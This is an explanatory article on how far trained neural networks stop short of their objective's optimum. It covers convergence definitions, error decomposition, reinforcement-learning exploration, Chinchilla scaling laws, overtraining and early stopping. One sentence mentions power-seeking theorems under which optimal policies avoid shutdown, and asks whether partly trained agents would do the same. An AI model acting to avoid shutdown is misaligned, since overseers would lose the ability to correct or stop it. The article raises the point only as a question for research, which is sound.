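# Non-convergence in neural network training: how far trained models stop short of their objective's optimum

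## What it means for training to converge, and to reach the optimum

A neural network is a function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to improve a chosen quantity, called the objective. The optimum is the best value the objective can take. Almost every training run ends before reaching the optimum, because the budget runs out or because further training would improve the objective too little to be worth continuing. People loosely call this non-convergence, and the gap is the difference between the value reached and the optimum.

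The gap between a trained network and the optimum matters because much of the theory about trained models describes the optimum. It is often much easier to work out what a perfect predictor or player would do than what a particular network will do after a particular amount of training. Whether conclusions about the optimum apply to the network depends on how far, and in what respects, the network falls short of it.

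Training either lowers an objective, called a loss, or raises one, called a reward. A language model, for example, gives a probability to every possible next word, and its loss on a word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. This loss is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Training that raises a reward is called reinforcement learning, and the model is called an agent. The agent acts and a game, program or person scores the result. Training then makes the actions that score well more probable. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each.

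Most training works by gradient descent. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A training step moves every weight a short way against its slope:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. In practice, each step uses slopes estimated from a small random batch of examples, which makes the method stochastic gradient descent. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training so that they can resume a run or examine an earlier version of the model.

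### Flat loss, still weights, best value

"The run has converged" can mean that the loss has stopped falling, that the weights have stopped moving, or that the loss has reached its lowest possible value. A run can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines convergence as a state in which loss values change very little, or not at all, with each iteration. It adds that a model converges when additional training won't improve it. This second condition is stronger, and a flat loss curve cannot establish it. Google warns of a "false sense of convergence" because the loss in deep learning sometimes stays level for many iterations and then drops again.

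A network with a single weight is enough to show that settling and reaching the optimum come apart. Take the loss

$$L(w) = 3w^4 - 16w^3 + 18w^2 + 27$$

The loss $3w^4-16w^3+18w^2+27$ has two minima, one at $w=0$, where the loss is 27, and one at $w=3$, where it is 0. A local maximum at $w=1$ separates them. The slope is $12w(w-1)(w-3)$, which is zero at all three points. If gradient descent starts at $w=0.5$ with a learning rate of 0.01, the slope is 7.5, so the first step takes the weight to 0.425. Later steps bring it down to 0, where the slope vanishes and the updates stop. If gradient descent starts at $w=1.5$ instead, the weight goes to 3, even though the starting losses are nearly the same, 29.7 and 28.7. Both runs converge in loss and in weights, but the first finishes 27 above the optimum, and training it for longer would not lower its loss.

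If the learning rate is raised to 0.03 and training restarts from $w=1.5$, the weight reaches the better valley but never settles, because each step is too long for the curvature at the bottom. The weight ends up jumping between about 2.70 and 3.20, and the loss alternates between roughly 2.7 and 1.5. Averaged over many steps, the loss is flat at about 2.1. The averaged loss has therefore converged, but the weight has not, and neither is at the optimum.

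Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, built a two-weight example of the same kind to explain what they had seen in real networks. In a large image classifier and in a language model, the training loss levelled off while the gradient stayed well away from zero, so the weights were still moving. But in their run on CIFAR-10, a much smaller image dataset, the gradient did go to zero.

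*Mean field* analysis studies neural networks in the idealised limit where their layers become infinitely wide. *Mean Field Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proves that in this limit any stationary point, meaning any setting at which training would stop moving, is a global minimum with zero loss, so there is no counterpart to the bad valley at $w=0$. But the theorem assumes that training converges, and the large but finite networks of Zhang and colleagues did not reach stationary points.

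*Dreams of AI alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists "optimal" among the terms that mislead people about trained models, and suggests "equilibrated-under-policy-updates" as more accurate. One commenter replied that people already use "converged" for this, and that it is a good choice. Another reader objected that "converged" seems to imply that the optimal policy is inevitable, when even ordinary supervised training can stop in a local minimum or on a flat stretch. A reply explained that convergence only means that the distance to some limit point goes to zero, and that the limit need not be unique or best. Newton's method for solving equations, for example, converges to different roots from different starting points. The objector accepted this, and another comment added that a model may also alternate between a range of policies.

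The mathematical reply is correct, but the worry was reasonable because many readers take "converged" to mean "finished". The reply also included a rule of thumb, which is to call a network converged once its weight updates become small enough. By that rule, some large networks with perfectly flat loss curves might never count as converged. It is safer to say what has settled (the loss, the behaviour or the weights) and to use "optimum" only for the best value of the objective.

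### Where the gap comes from

"Best" needs a qualifier too, since the best this network could do is usually worse than the best anything could do. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, turned the difference into an accounting identity. Write $E(f)$ for the expected loss of a predictor $f$ on fresh data. Let $f^*$ be the best predictor of any kind, $f^*_F$ the best one that the chosen family of functions contains (for a network, the best under any setting of its weights), $f_n$ the member of the family with the lowest loss on the $n$ training examples, and $\tilde f_n$ the one that the run actually returned. Then, averaging over the random draw of the training set,

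$$E(\tilde f_n)-E(f^*) = \underbrace{E(f^*_F)-E(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{E(f_n)-E(f^*_F)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{E(\tilde f_n)-E(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

Approximation error arises when the network cannot represent the best predictor, just as a straight line cannot follow a curve however long one fits it. Estimation error arises because the data are finite, so $f_n$ fits chance features of its examples along with the pattern. Optimisation error arises when training does not reach $f_n$. For a loss with many valleys, this term covers two different failures, stopping too early and settling in the wrong valley. Even $f^*$ usually has some loss, because no predictor can be certain which of several plausible words a writer will choose next, so a loss above zero does not by itself indicate any of these three errors.

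The optimisation term can be negative, unlike the approximation and estimation terms, because $f_n$ is chosen to be the best predictor on the training examples rather than on fresh data. A run that stops short of $f_n$ may therefore produce a predictor that does better on fresh data, which is why early stopping is worth trying.

Bottou and Bousquet studied how thoroughly to optimise when examples or computing time are limited. When examples are scarce and time is plentiful, it is best to drive the optimisation error down to almost nothing. When time is the binding limit, careful optimisation uses up time that could have gone on more examples. To get within $\rho$ of the best training loss, gradient descent over the full training set needs a number of steps that grows like $\log(1/\rho)$, while the stochastic version, which uses one example per step, needs a number that grows like $1/\rho$.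 Tightening $\rho$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 roughly doubles the number of steps for full gradient descent and multiplies it by a hundred for the stochastic version. Although the stochastic method is clearly the worse optimiser, each of its steps takes about $n$ times less computation on a training set of $n$ examples, and in their asymptotic bounds it reaches a given error on fresh data sooner. They derived this for convex losses and for predictors that are linear in their weights, so it is only a guide for neural networks. The same trade-off appears in scaling laws, the fitted curves developers use to choose a model's size and training length.

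Reinforcement learning adds a source of error that this identity does not include. Bottou and Bousquet assume a fixed set of examples that does not depend on the model. An agent's own actions produce its training data, and an action it never tries earns no reward for training to reinforce. According to *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2018), training may converge to a poor policy if it does not sample many different situations and actions. Suppose only one sequence of $N$ two-way choices leads to the reward. Random choices find it on average once in $2^N$ attempts, which is about a million for $N=20$ and about $10^{15}$ for $N=50$. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) gives an expected learning time of that order for an agent that only exploits what it already knows. Until the agent finds the reward, its training curve is flat, and it has converged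 by the glossary's definition.

*Where Did My Optimum Go?* (2019) notes that the optimisation target and its local optima change as an agent improves.

Can one tell behaviour that an agent never found from behaviour that it found and failed to learn? Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, proposes a way. Let $V^*$ be the value of the optimal policy, $\hat V$ the value of the best experience the agent generated during training, and $V_\theta$ the average value of the policy it learned. Then

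$$V^* - V_\theta = (V^* - \hat V) + (\hat V - V_\theta)$$

The left bracket is the return the agent missed by not finding better behaviour, and the right bracket is the return it missed by not learning to match the best behaviour it found. The right bracket can be measured from a log of the episodes, without knowing $V^*$. Berseth mostly takes $\hat V$ to be the average return of the best 5 per cent of episodes. Across a range of games and simulated control tasks, with two standard algorithms, the best experience was two to three times better than the learned policy. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game known for its rare rewards, the policy's average score was close to zero even though the agent had produced many high-scoring episodes. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task that current algorithms handle easily, there was almost no difference. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states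 raised scores and widened the difference between the best experience and the learned policy.

The factor of two to three probably overstates the failure to learn, because the best 5 per cent of any varied set of episodes beats the average, partly by luck. Berseth repeated the measurement in fully deterministic games, where the environment adds no randomness, and still found a difference. But in one of those games, a simplified Breakout, removing the random moves that the algorithm makes to explore brought the score close to the best 5 per cent, so those moves caused some of the shortfall there.

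### Score, behaviour and weights

All of these quantities are differences in score, that is, in loss or reward. One can also ask how differently the trained model and the optimal one behave. When both give probabilities to actions, the usual measure is the KL divergence,

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as $p$ moves away from $q$. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Or one can compare the weights, typically by the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers.

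An agent can score close to the optimum and still behave very differently from the optimal policy. Suppose it faces the same choice a thousand times, between an option that gives a reward of 1.00 and one that gives 0.99. If it always takes the poorer option, its score is within 1 per cent of optimal, but it disagrees with the optimal policy on every decision. An agent can also match the optimal policy on 99.9 per cent of its moves and score nothing, if its one wrong move in a thousand loses the game. Training does little to correct choices that barely affect the objective, so a near-optimal score is weak evidence that any particular action is optimal, unless that action greatly affects the score.

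Distance in weights is even harder to interpret, because swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) reports that networks keep moving through weight space after their performance has converged. Sometimes the function changes too. In *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018), a network trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent kept changing its outputs long after its test error had levelled off. With a method designed to limit changes in the outputs, the function settled but the weights kept drifting. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) reports that certain measured properties of the learned function can settle into a stable distribution, whatever the starting point, even though the weights never converge.

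Small changes in weights can also be harmful. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) found that a few weights had a disproportionately large effect on the loss when individually set to zero after training. It also found that runs from slightly different starting weights did not come back together, possibly because they were heading for different minima.

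For any trained model, we can ask how far it is from the optimum, in whichever measure bears on the claim being made, and whether a prediction derived from the optimum still holds at that distance. The distance alone does not settle the second question. A chess program can be far from perfect play and still take an undefended queen, as a perfect player would. A model with a nearly optimal score may still differ from the optimal policy on exactly the choice the prediction concerns. The power-seeking theorems are about how often optimal policies keep their options open, for instance by avoiding shutdown, so the question for them is whether a partly trained agent would do the same.

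## Language-model pretraining: why the cheapest run stops early

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model. Developers train the network on a very large collection of text, split into tokens that are each a word or part of a word, to lower its loss on predicting the next token. They usually know in advance how much computation they can use, because they know how many chips they have and for how long. They have to choose how many parameters (weights) the network should have and how many tokens to train it on.

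A larger network can eventually reach a lower loss, but it needs more computation per token, so the same amount of computation covers fewer tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes roughly $C = 6ND$ operations. For a fixed $C$, the network that reaches the lowest loss is so large that its loss is still falling when it has used all $C$ operations.

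### Ten per cent above the converged loss

The first well-known version of this result came from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that a sum of two terms described their loss curves well:

$$L(N,S) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.077} + \left(\frac{S_c}{S}\right)^{0.76}$$

Here $S$ is the number of training steps, and $N_c$ and $S_c$ are fitted constants. The size term is the loss that a network with $N$ parameters would approach with unlimited training and text, so it estimates the best loss for that network. The steps term is the part of the loss that further training would remove.

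Suppose the budget is fixed and each step uses the same number of tokens. A network with 1 per cent more parameters then gets 1 per cent fewer steps. The size term falls by 0.077 per cent of itself and the steps term rises by 0.76 per cent of itself. If the fall is bigger than the rise, the network should be larger, and if it is smaller, the network should be smaller. At the best size they cancel:

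$$0.077 \times \text{size term} = 0.76 \times \text{steps term}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\text{steps term}}{\text{size term}} = \frac{0.077}{0.76} \approx 0.10$$

The run should therefore stop when its loss is about 10 per cent above the converged loss, whatever the compute budget. Kaplan and colleagues also let the number of tokens per step vary with the loss, as it does in efficient training. The ratio of the two losses stays the same, because at the optimum a small change in $N$ doesn't affect the loss.

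Most of the compute budget goes to adding parameters, even though doubling them cuts the size term by only 5 per cent, while doubling the steps cuts the steps term by 41 per cent. The steps term shrinks so fast that it is soon very small, and after that a 5 per cent cut in the much larger size term lowers the loss more.

Kaplan and colleagues compared this with what they took to be common practice, training until the loss was about 2 per cent above its converged value. To reach the same loss, a run that stops at 10 per cent needs a lower size term, so its network must be $(1.10/1.02)^{1/0.077} \approx 2.7$ times larger. But its steps term can be more than four times as large, so it needs 7.7 times fewer updates. Overall, it uses 65 per cent less computation.

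The optimum is also quite flat. By the same formula, a network between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size reaches a given loss with at most 20 per cent more computation. Developers who want a small model for other reasons can therefore train one with fairly little extra computation.

The 2020 formula can't be right at very large scale, because both its terms go to zero, which would mean a loss of zero, and no predictor of real text can achieve that. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that their trends must level off eventually. A more immediate problem was their recommendation to use ten times the computation to train a model about five times larger on only about twice the data. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

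### The Chinchilla form

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the exercise in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), using more than 400 training runs on models of up to 16 billion parameters. They agreed that a large model should stop training before it reaches its lowest possible loss, but concluded that it should train on far more tokens than the 2020 formula implied.

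They attribute part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which decays on a preset schedule in these runs. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for runs of every length. The loss measured partway through a long schedule is worse than the loss of a run planned to end at that point, so short training looked less effective than it is. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) mentions another explanation from later work, which is that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters (which convert tokens into lists of numbers) when counting a model's size.

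The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted has a floor:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss of an ideal predictor. The size term $A/N^\alpha$ is the extra loss of a perfectly trained network that has only $N$ parameters. The data term $B/D^\beta$ is there because the network isn't trained to convergence. In Bottou and Bousquet's accounting, the size term is approximation error, and the data term covers estimation and optimisation error together. One can't easily pull those two apart here, because these runs go through their text about once, so that more steps and more data are the same thing. (Repeated passes over limited text raise separate problems, which belong with early stopping.)

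To find the best $N$, substitute $D = C/(6N)$ and set the derivative to zero:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial N} = \frac{1}{N}\left(-\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \beta\,\frac{B}{D^\beta}\right) = 0 \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \frac{B/D^\beta}{A/N^\alpha} = \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

By the same balance as before, the published exponents of $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$ mean that the data term should be about 1.2 times the size term at the optimum. When the exponents are nearly equal, parameters and tokens should grow at nearly the same rate.

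Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the best allocation in two ways that don't use this formula. In one, they found the training run with the lowest loss at each level of computation. In the other, they fixed nine computation budgets and varied the model size within each. These methods gave roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The team then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of computation as Gopher. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large text collection. It also scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0 per cent.

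### Seventy billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens

How far above its own best loss did Chinchilla stop? The answer depends on the coefficients, and the published ones were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published figure and fitted the formula again. The table gives the predicted loss, in nats per token, from the coefficients printed in 2022, from the more precise values that Besiroglu and colleagues found in comments in the paper's source file, and from their refit. (Some sums differ in the last digit because of rounding.)

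| | 2022, as printed | 2022, unrounded | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.690 | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Size term, $A/N^\alpha$ | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Data term, $B/D^\beta$ | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.937 | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Loss with infinite data, $E + A/N^\alpha$ | 1.773 | 1.779 | 1.899 |
| Gap | 9.2% | 8.0% | 4.0% |

The unrounded exponent $\beta$ was 0.2849, and rounding it to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. The rest of the error came from a failure to converge. The curve-fitting program averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made the quantity it was minimising so small that it stopped too soon. The 2022 team later confirmed this.

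The 4 per cent figure is more credible because the refit matches the recovered data better and agrees with the two methods that don't use the formula. The refit gives a best ratio of around 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the 2022 coefficients imply about 70, more than three times what DeepMind used. With the refit, Chinchilla's data term is 0.92 times its size term, close to the 0.95 required by the balance condition, so the run stopped almost exactly where it should have. With the 2022 coefficients, the data term is nearly 2 times the size term, when it should be 1.2 times. Still, the refit relies on losses read from a colour scale to within about 0.01, and the standard error of its estimate of $B$ is more than half the estimate.

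A gap of 0.075 nats means that Chinchilla gave the actual next token a probability about 7 per cent lower, on geometric average, than the same network would have given after unlimited training. Most of Chinchilla's loss is $E$, which no amount of training can remove. After subtracting $E$, its excess loss is 0.157, nearly twice the 0.081 that the same network would reach with infinite data. This ratio is about the same for every compute-optimal run, because the balance condition fixes the ratio of the two terms. As a percentage of total loss, however, the gap shrinks as the budget grows. The 2020 result gave a constant 10 per cent only because its formula had no irreducible term like $E$.

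The refit also shows why nobody would train a network long enough to close the gap. Chinchilla's network could approach a loss of 1.899 only with unlimited training, but a model of about 480 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens would reach the same loss with roughly 40 times Chinchilla's computation. For any network, beyond some finite amount of computation, it is better to train a larger one and stop that one early too.

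*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* perturbed the method in various ways and found that the advice held up. The best ratio of tokens to parameters may still depend on the text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which the best ratio was lower for higher-quality data. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw some curvature at large compute budgets, which suggests that their straight-line extrapolation overestimates the best model size there.

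### The loss that training can't remove

Because $E$ is the loss of the best predictor of any kind, it has an exact mathematical meaning. Let $P$ be the true probabilities of the next token given the text before it, and let $Q$ be the model's probabilities. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) writes the loss as

$$L = H(P) + \mathbb{E}\big[D(P\,\|\,Q)\big]$$

The first part, $H(P)$, is the entropy of the next token, which is the average loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. The second part is the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. If the fitted formula is right, $E$ estimates the entropy, and the size and data terms together estimate the divergence.

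Researchers can measure a model's loss, but not how much of it is the entropy of the test text and how much is the model's own error. The loss is an upper bound on the entropy. Measuring the gap between them would require the true probabilities, which can't be found by counting because almost every long passage occurs only once, with one continuation.

The remaining option is to extrapolate from models that are still improving, which works better for some data than for others. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, estimated the lowest achievable loss for images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. They got 3.12 nats per token by extrapolating in model size and 3.13 by extrapolating in computation, and models with a billion parameters came within a few nats per image of that floor. They didn't fit a floor for language, and said that even the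 largest models didn't yet allow a meaningful estimate of its entropy.

Kaplan and colleagues found that two of their trends contradicted each other beyond a loss of about 1.7 nats per token. They conjectured that this loss might roughly be the entropy of text, but warned that the point where the trends crossed was highly uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a similar value, 1.69, two years later, but I would not read anything into the similarity, since the two teams used different text and tokenized it differently.

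The refit moved $E$ from 1.69 to 1.82, a change larger than Chinchilla's whole data term, but both sets of coefficients predict similar losses for Chinchilla, 1.94 and 1.97. A loss curve that falls slowly toward a low floor can look much like one that falls quickly toward a higher floor over the range where there are data, and the two separate only far beyond it. Text also has no single entropy. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) points out that conditioning on more preceding text never raises the entropy, so a model with a longer context may have a lower floor.

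A model whose loss is close to the floor may still have a lot left to learn. Henighan and colleagues trained image models further to classify images, and the larger models kept getting better at classification even at sizes where the original loss had almost stopped improving. Something similar may be true of text. The refitted formula gives a loss of 2.00 nats for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, yet their MMLU scores differ by more than seven points. Some of that gap may come from other changes, such as Chinchilla's different optimiser. Still, a claim about what an ideal predictor would do could easily be false for a model whose loss is only a few hundredths of a nat higher.

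### Small models trained past the optimum

With the refitted coefficients, 1.974 is close to the lowest loss achievable with Chinchilla's training budget, 1.899 is the lowest that its network could approach, and 1.817 is the lowest for any predictor. "Compute-optimal" refers only to the first of these. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising the training loss at a fixed training budget. The rule leaves out the compute needed to use the model afterwards, about two operations per parameter for every token.

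Developers who expect heavy use therefore choose a smaller model and train it for longer. Meta trained Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. For these figures, the refitted formula gives a loss of 2.02, slightly worse than Chinchilla's, with about 22 per cent more training compute. But processing each token takes about a ninth as much compute, and the loss is only 1.6 per cent above what the network would reach with infinite data. Meta used different text and different tokens, so these comparisons are rough. Llama-3-8B is closer to the optimum of its own objective than Chinchilla is, although it is badly overtrained for its training budget.

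More recent work covers a wide range of token-to-parameter ratios. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, trained the Celerity family of models at 20, 80 and 234 tokens per parameter. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes 1-billion-parameter research models trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 100 times the compute-optimal amount.

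| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama-3-8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
| Largest Celerity model (2025) | 3.9 billion | about 0.9 trillion | 234 |
| Research models without learning-rate decay (2026) | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 2,000 |

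Even heavily overtrained models often keep improving, though slowly. Bergsma and colleagues quote Meta's report that the training curves of its Llama 2 models "did not show any sign of saturation". In their own experiments, the loss dropped early and then stayed nearly flat for longer in runs with more tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla formula gives a curve of the same shape, and for a model with Llama-3-8B's parameter and token counts, it predicts that another 15 trillion tokens would lower the loss by only about 0.007.

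Bergsma and colleagues chose 234 tokens per parameter for Celerity's longest runs by estimating how much extra training computation a smaller model needs. They estimated that a model with 62 per cent fewer parameters could reach the same loss as a compute-optimal run at 20 tokens per parameter, using 67 per cent more training computation. Doubling the computation again would remove only about another 11 per cent of the parameters. One can calculate from these figures when the smaller model starts to save computation overall. If the compute-optimal run trains $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens, the smaller model needs an extra $0.67 \times 6ND$ operations to train and saves $0.62 \times 2N$ on every token it later processes, so it breaks even after about $3.2D$ tokens of use. For a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens, that is around 650 billion tokens.

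The case for small models is stronger if users can draw several answers to the same question and keep a correct one. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added a term $G/k^\gamma$ to the Chinchilla formula, where $k$ is the number of attempts. With a fixed budget for running the model, a smaller network gets more attempts. The balance condition then becomes

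$$\alpha \times \text{size term} = \beta \times \text{data term} + \gamma \times \text{attempts term}$$

The added term on the right means the data term must be a smaller fraction of the size term than before, so the best model is smaller and trains for longer. Roberts and colleagues fitted this to 106 checkpoints and found that the best allocation moved far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained models in the recommended region, and these did better than the compute-optimal ones.

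The models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the test tasks were fairly simple. A question also counted as solved if any attempt was right, which is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt that was. This is often possible for a mathematical proof or a computer program, but usually not for an essay.

### When a lower loss makes a worse starting point

Developers rarely release a pretrained model as it is. They fine-tune it first, training it further on a smaller dataset, such as one of instructions and good responses. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that long pretraining can make the fine-tuned model worse even while the pretrained model is still improving.

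Researchers fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on the same instruction data. Before fine-tuning, later checkpoints did better on every task tested. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining scored up to 3 per cent lower on a test of instruction following than the one with 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent lower on several standard benchmarks. It performed at the level of a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

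To see why, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models, of 15 to 90 million parameters, and added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. At first the model improves faster than it becomes fragile, so its loss after the noise falls with more pretraining. Later the added fragility outweighs the improvement, and the loss after the noise rises. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same U-shaped curve, and with larger learning rates the loss began to rise after less pretraining.

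The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This is weak evidence that larger models avoid it, because this model was trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter, against 3,000 for the smaller model. If the turning point depends on tokens per parameter, which nobody has shown, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach it at around 17 trillion tokens.

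The fragility may come from the decay of the learning rate during pretraining rather than from the number of tokens. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that the decay causes it by leaving the model in a region where the loss curves more steeply around the final weights. They also fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models to the same loss at different learning rates, and lower rates preserved more of the models' original abilities. If they are right, a developer could keep the long run and its lower loss, and avoid at least some of the damage by changing the learning rate at the end of pretraining or during fine-tuning.

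## Early stopping, and flat loss curves with weights still moving

Chinchilla's scaling law describes runs that go through their text about once. Developers who have enough computation to keep training after that repeat the text, and each full pass is called an epoch. The training loss keeps falling with each epoch, but the loss on held-out text, which the model never trains on, eventually starts to rise. With early stopping, engineers end the run at that point or go back to the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss. The method is old. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) cites a 1989 paper on neural networks and a 1974 paper in applied mathematics.

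### Finished in one direction, barely started in another

Take a loss with two weights, each measured from its best value and each starting at a distance of 1:

$$L = \tfrac12\left(1\cdot w_1^2 + 0.001\cdot w_2^2\right)$$

The numbers 1 and 0.001 are the curvatures, which set how fast the slope grows with distance from the minimum. With a step size of 0.1, each gradient descent step multiplies $w_1$ by 0.9 and $w_2$ by 0.9999.

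| Steps | Distance left, first weight | Distance left, second weight | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.999 | 87.8% |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.990 | 99.90% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.905 | 99.92% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.368 | 99.99% |

After 1,000 steps the loss has fallen by more than 99.9 per cent, but the second weight has moved less than 10 per cent of the way to its optimum. It needs about 23,000 steps to cover 90 per cent. A larger step size would speed this up, but above 2 the first weight would overshoot by more each time and training would diverge. The steepest direction therefore limits the step size for all the others.

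A stopped model can therefore have converged in some directions and barely moved in others, and we can't tell which from its loss. After 1,000 steps, the first weight matches its optimal value to dozens of decimal places, while the second is still far from its optimum. Real networks have far more directions, and *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found vastly different curvatures among them.

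### Why the held-out loss turns upward

Suppose the two weights belong to a linear predictor whose two inputs have variances 1 and 0.001. The true value of each weight is 1, training starts from 0, and the targets of the 100 training examples include random noise of variance 1. The training loss then has roughly the curvatures above. Because the predictor also fits the noise, the loss's minimum typically differs from the true weights by about 0.1 in the first weight and 3.2 in the second. The second error is larger because the second input varies so little that 100 examples contain hardly any information about its weight.

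If training has covered a fraction $f$ of the way to the training minimum in a direction with curvature $h$, that direction adds on average

$$\tfrac12\left[\,h(1-f)^2 + 0.01f^2\,\right]$$

to the loss on fresh data. The first term is what the model has yet to learn, and it shrinks as training goes on. The second is the noise that the model has fitted, and it grows. Their sum is lowest at $f = h/(h+0.01)$, which is 99 per cent of the way for the first weight and only 9 per cent for the second.

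After 1,000 steps, the two weights have covered 100 per cent and 9.5 per cent of the distance to the training minimum, which is nearly the best place to stop for loss on fresh data. If the run continued until both weights reached that minimum, the training loss would fall at every step, but the expected excess loss on fresh data would rise from 0.0055 to 0.0100. In Bottou and Bousquet's accounting, the optimisation error is therefore negative.

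### Stopping early and penalising large weights

We can also limit the fitting of noise by adding a penalty on the size of the weights, $\tfrac12\mu(w_1^2+w_2^2)$, and training all the way to the new minimum. Statisticians call this ridge regression, and the usual version for neural networks is weight decay. The penalty $\mu$ pulls each weight toward zero, so it ends up a fraction $h/(h+\mu)$ of the way from zero to the unpenalised minimum.

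With $\mu = 0.01$, the two fractions are 99 per cent and 9.1 per cent, very close to where the 1,000-step run stopped. The matching penalty is one divided by the product of step size and number of steps, here $1/(0.1 \times 1{,}000) = 0.01$. For least squares with infinitely small steps, *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* proves that a run stopped at any time $t$ has an expected estimation error at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with penalty $1/t$, whatever the inputs.

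According to *Regularization-wise double descent* (2022), matching early stopping exactly requires a separate penalty for each weight, set from the weight's step size and the variance of its input. In the two-weight example, the penalty is about 0.0095 on the second weight and practically zero on the first. With a single penalty and a single step size for every weight, the two methods generally give different errors.

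The two methods also partly replace each other. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) simulated problems with 40 examples and 100 weights, and found that early stopping helped when the penalty was below about 0.31 but not at or above that value. Likewise, in the two-weight example, a penalty of 0.01 already puts both weights where the expected loss on fresh data is lowest, so a run that starts from zero and stops short of the penalised minimum does worse.

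These results are for least squares, where the curvature doesn't change during training. They are a reason to expect weight decay and early stopping to interact in deep networks, but they can't be used to predict how strongly.

### Repeated passes over the same text

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, measured the best stopping point for language models. They trained on fixed subsets of FineWeb, a collection of web text, and regularly checked the loss on 10 million held-out tokens. One experiment used an 85-million-parameter model and varied the corpus, while another used a 100-million-token corpus and trained 18 models of different sizes for 40 epochs each. The held-out loss fell and then rose, while the training loss kept falling.

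| What varied | From | To | Best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus size, with 85 million parameters | 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens | 14 to 9 |
| Model size, with 100 million tokens | 11 million parameters | 680 million parameters | 21 to 6 |

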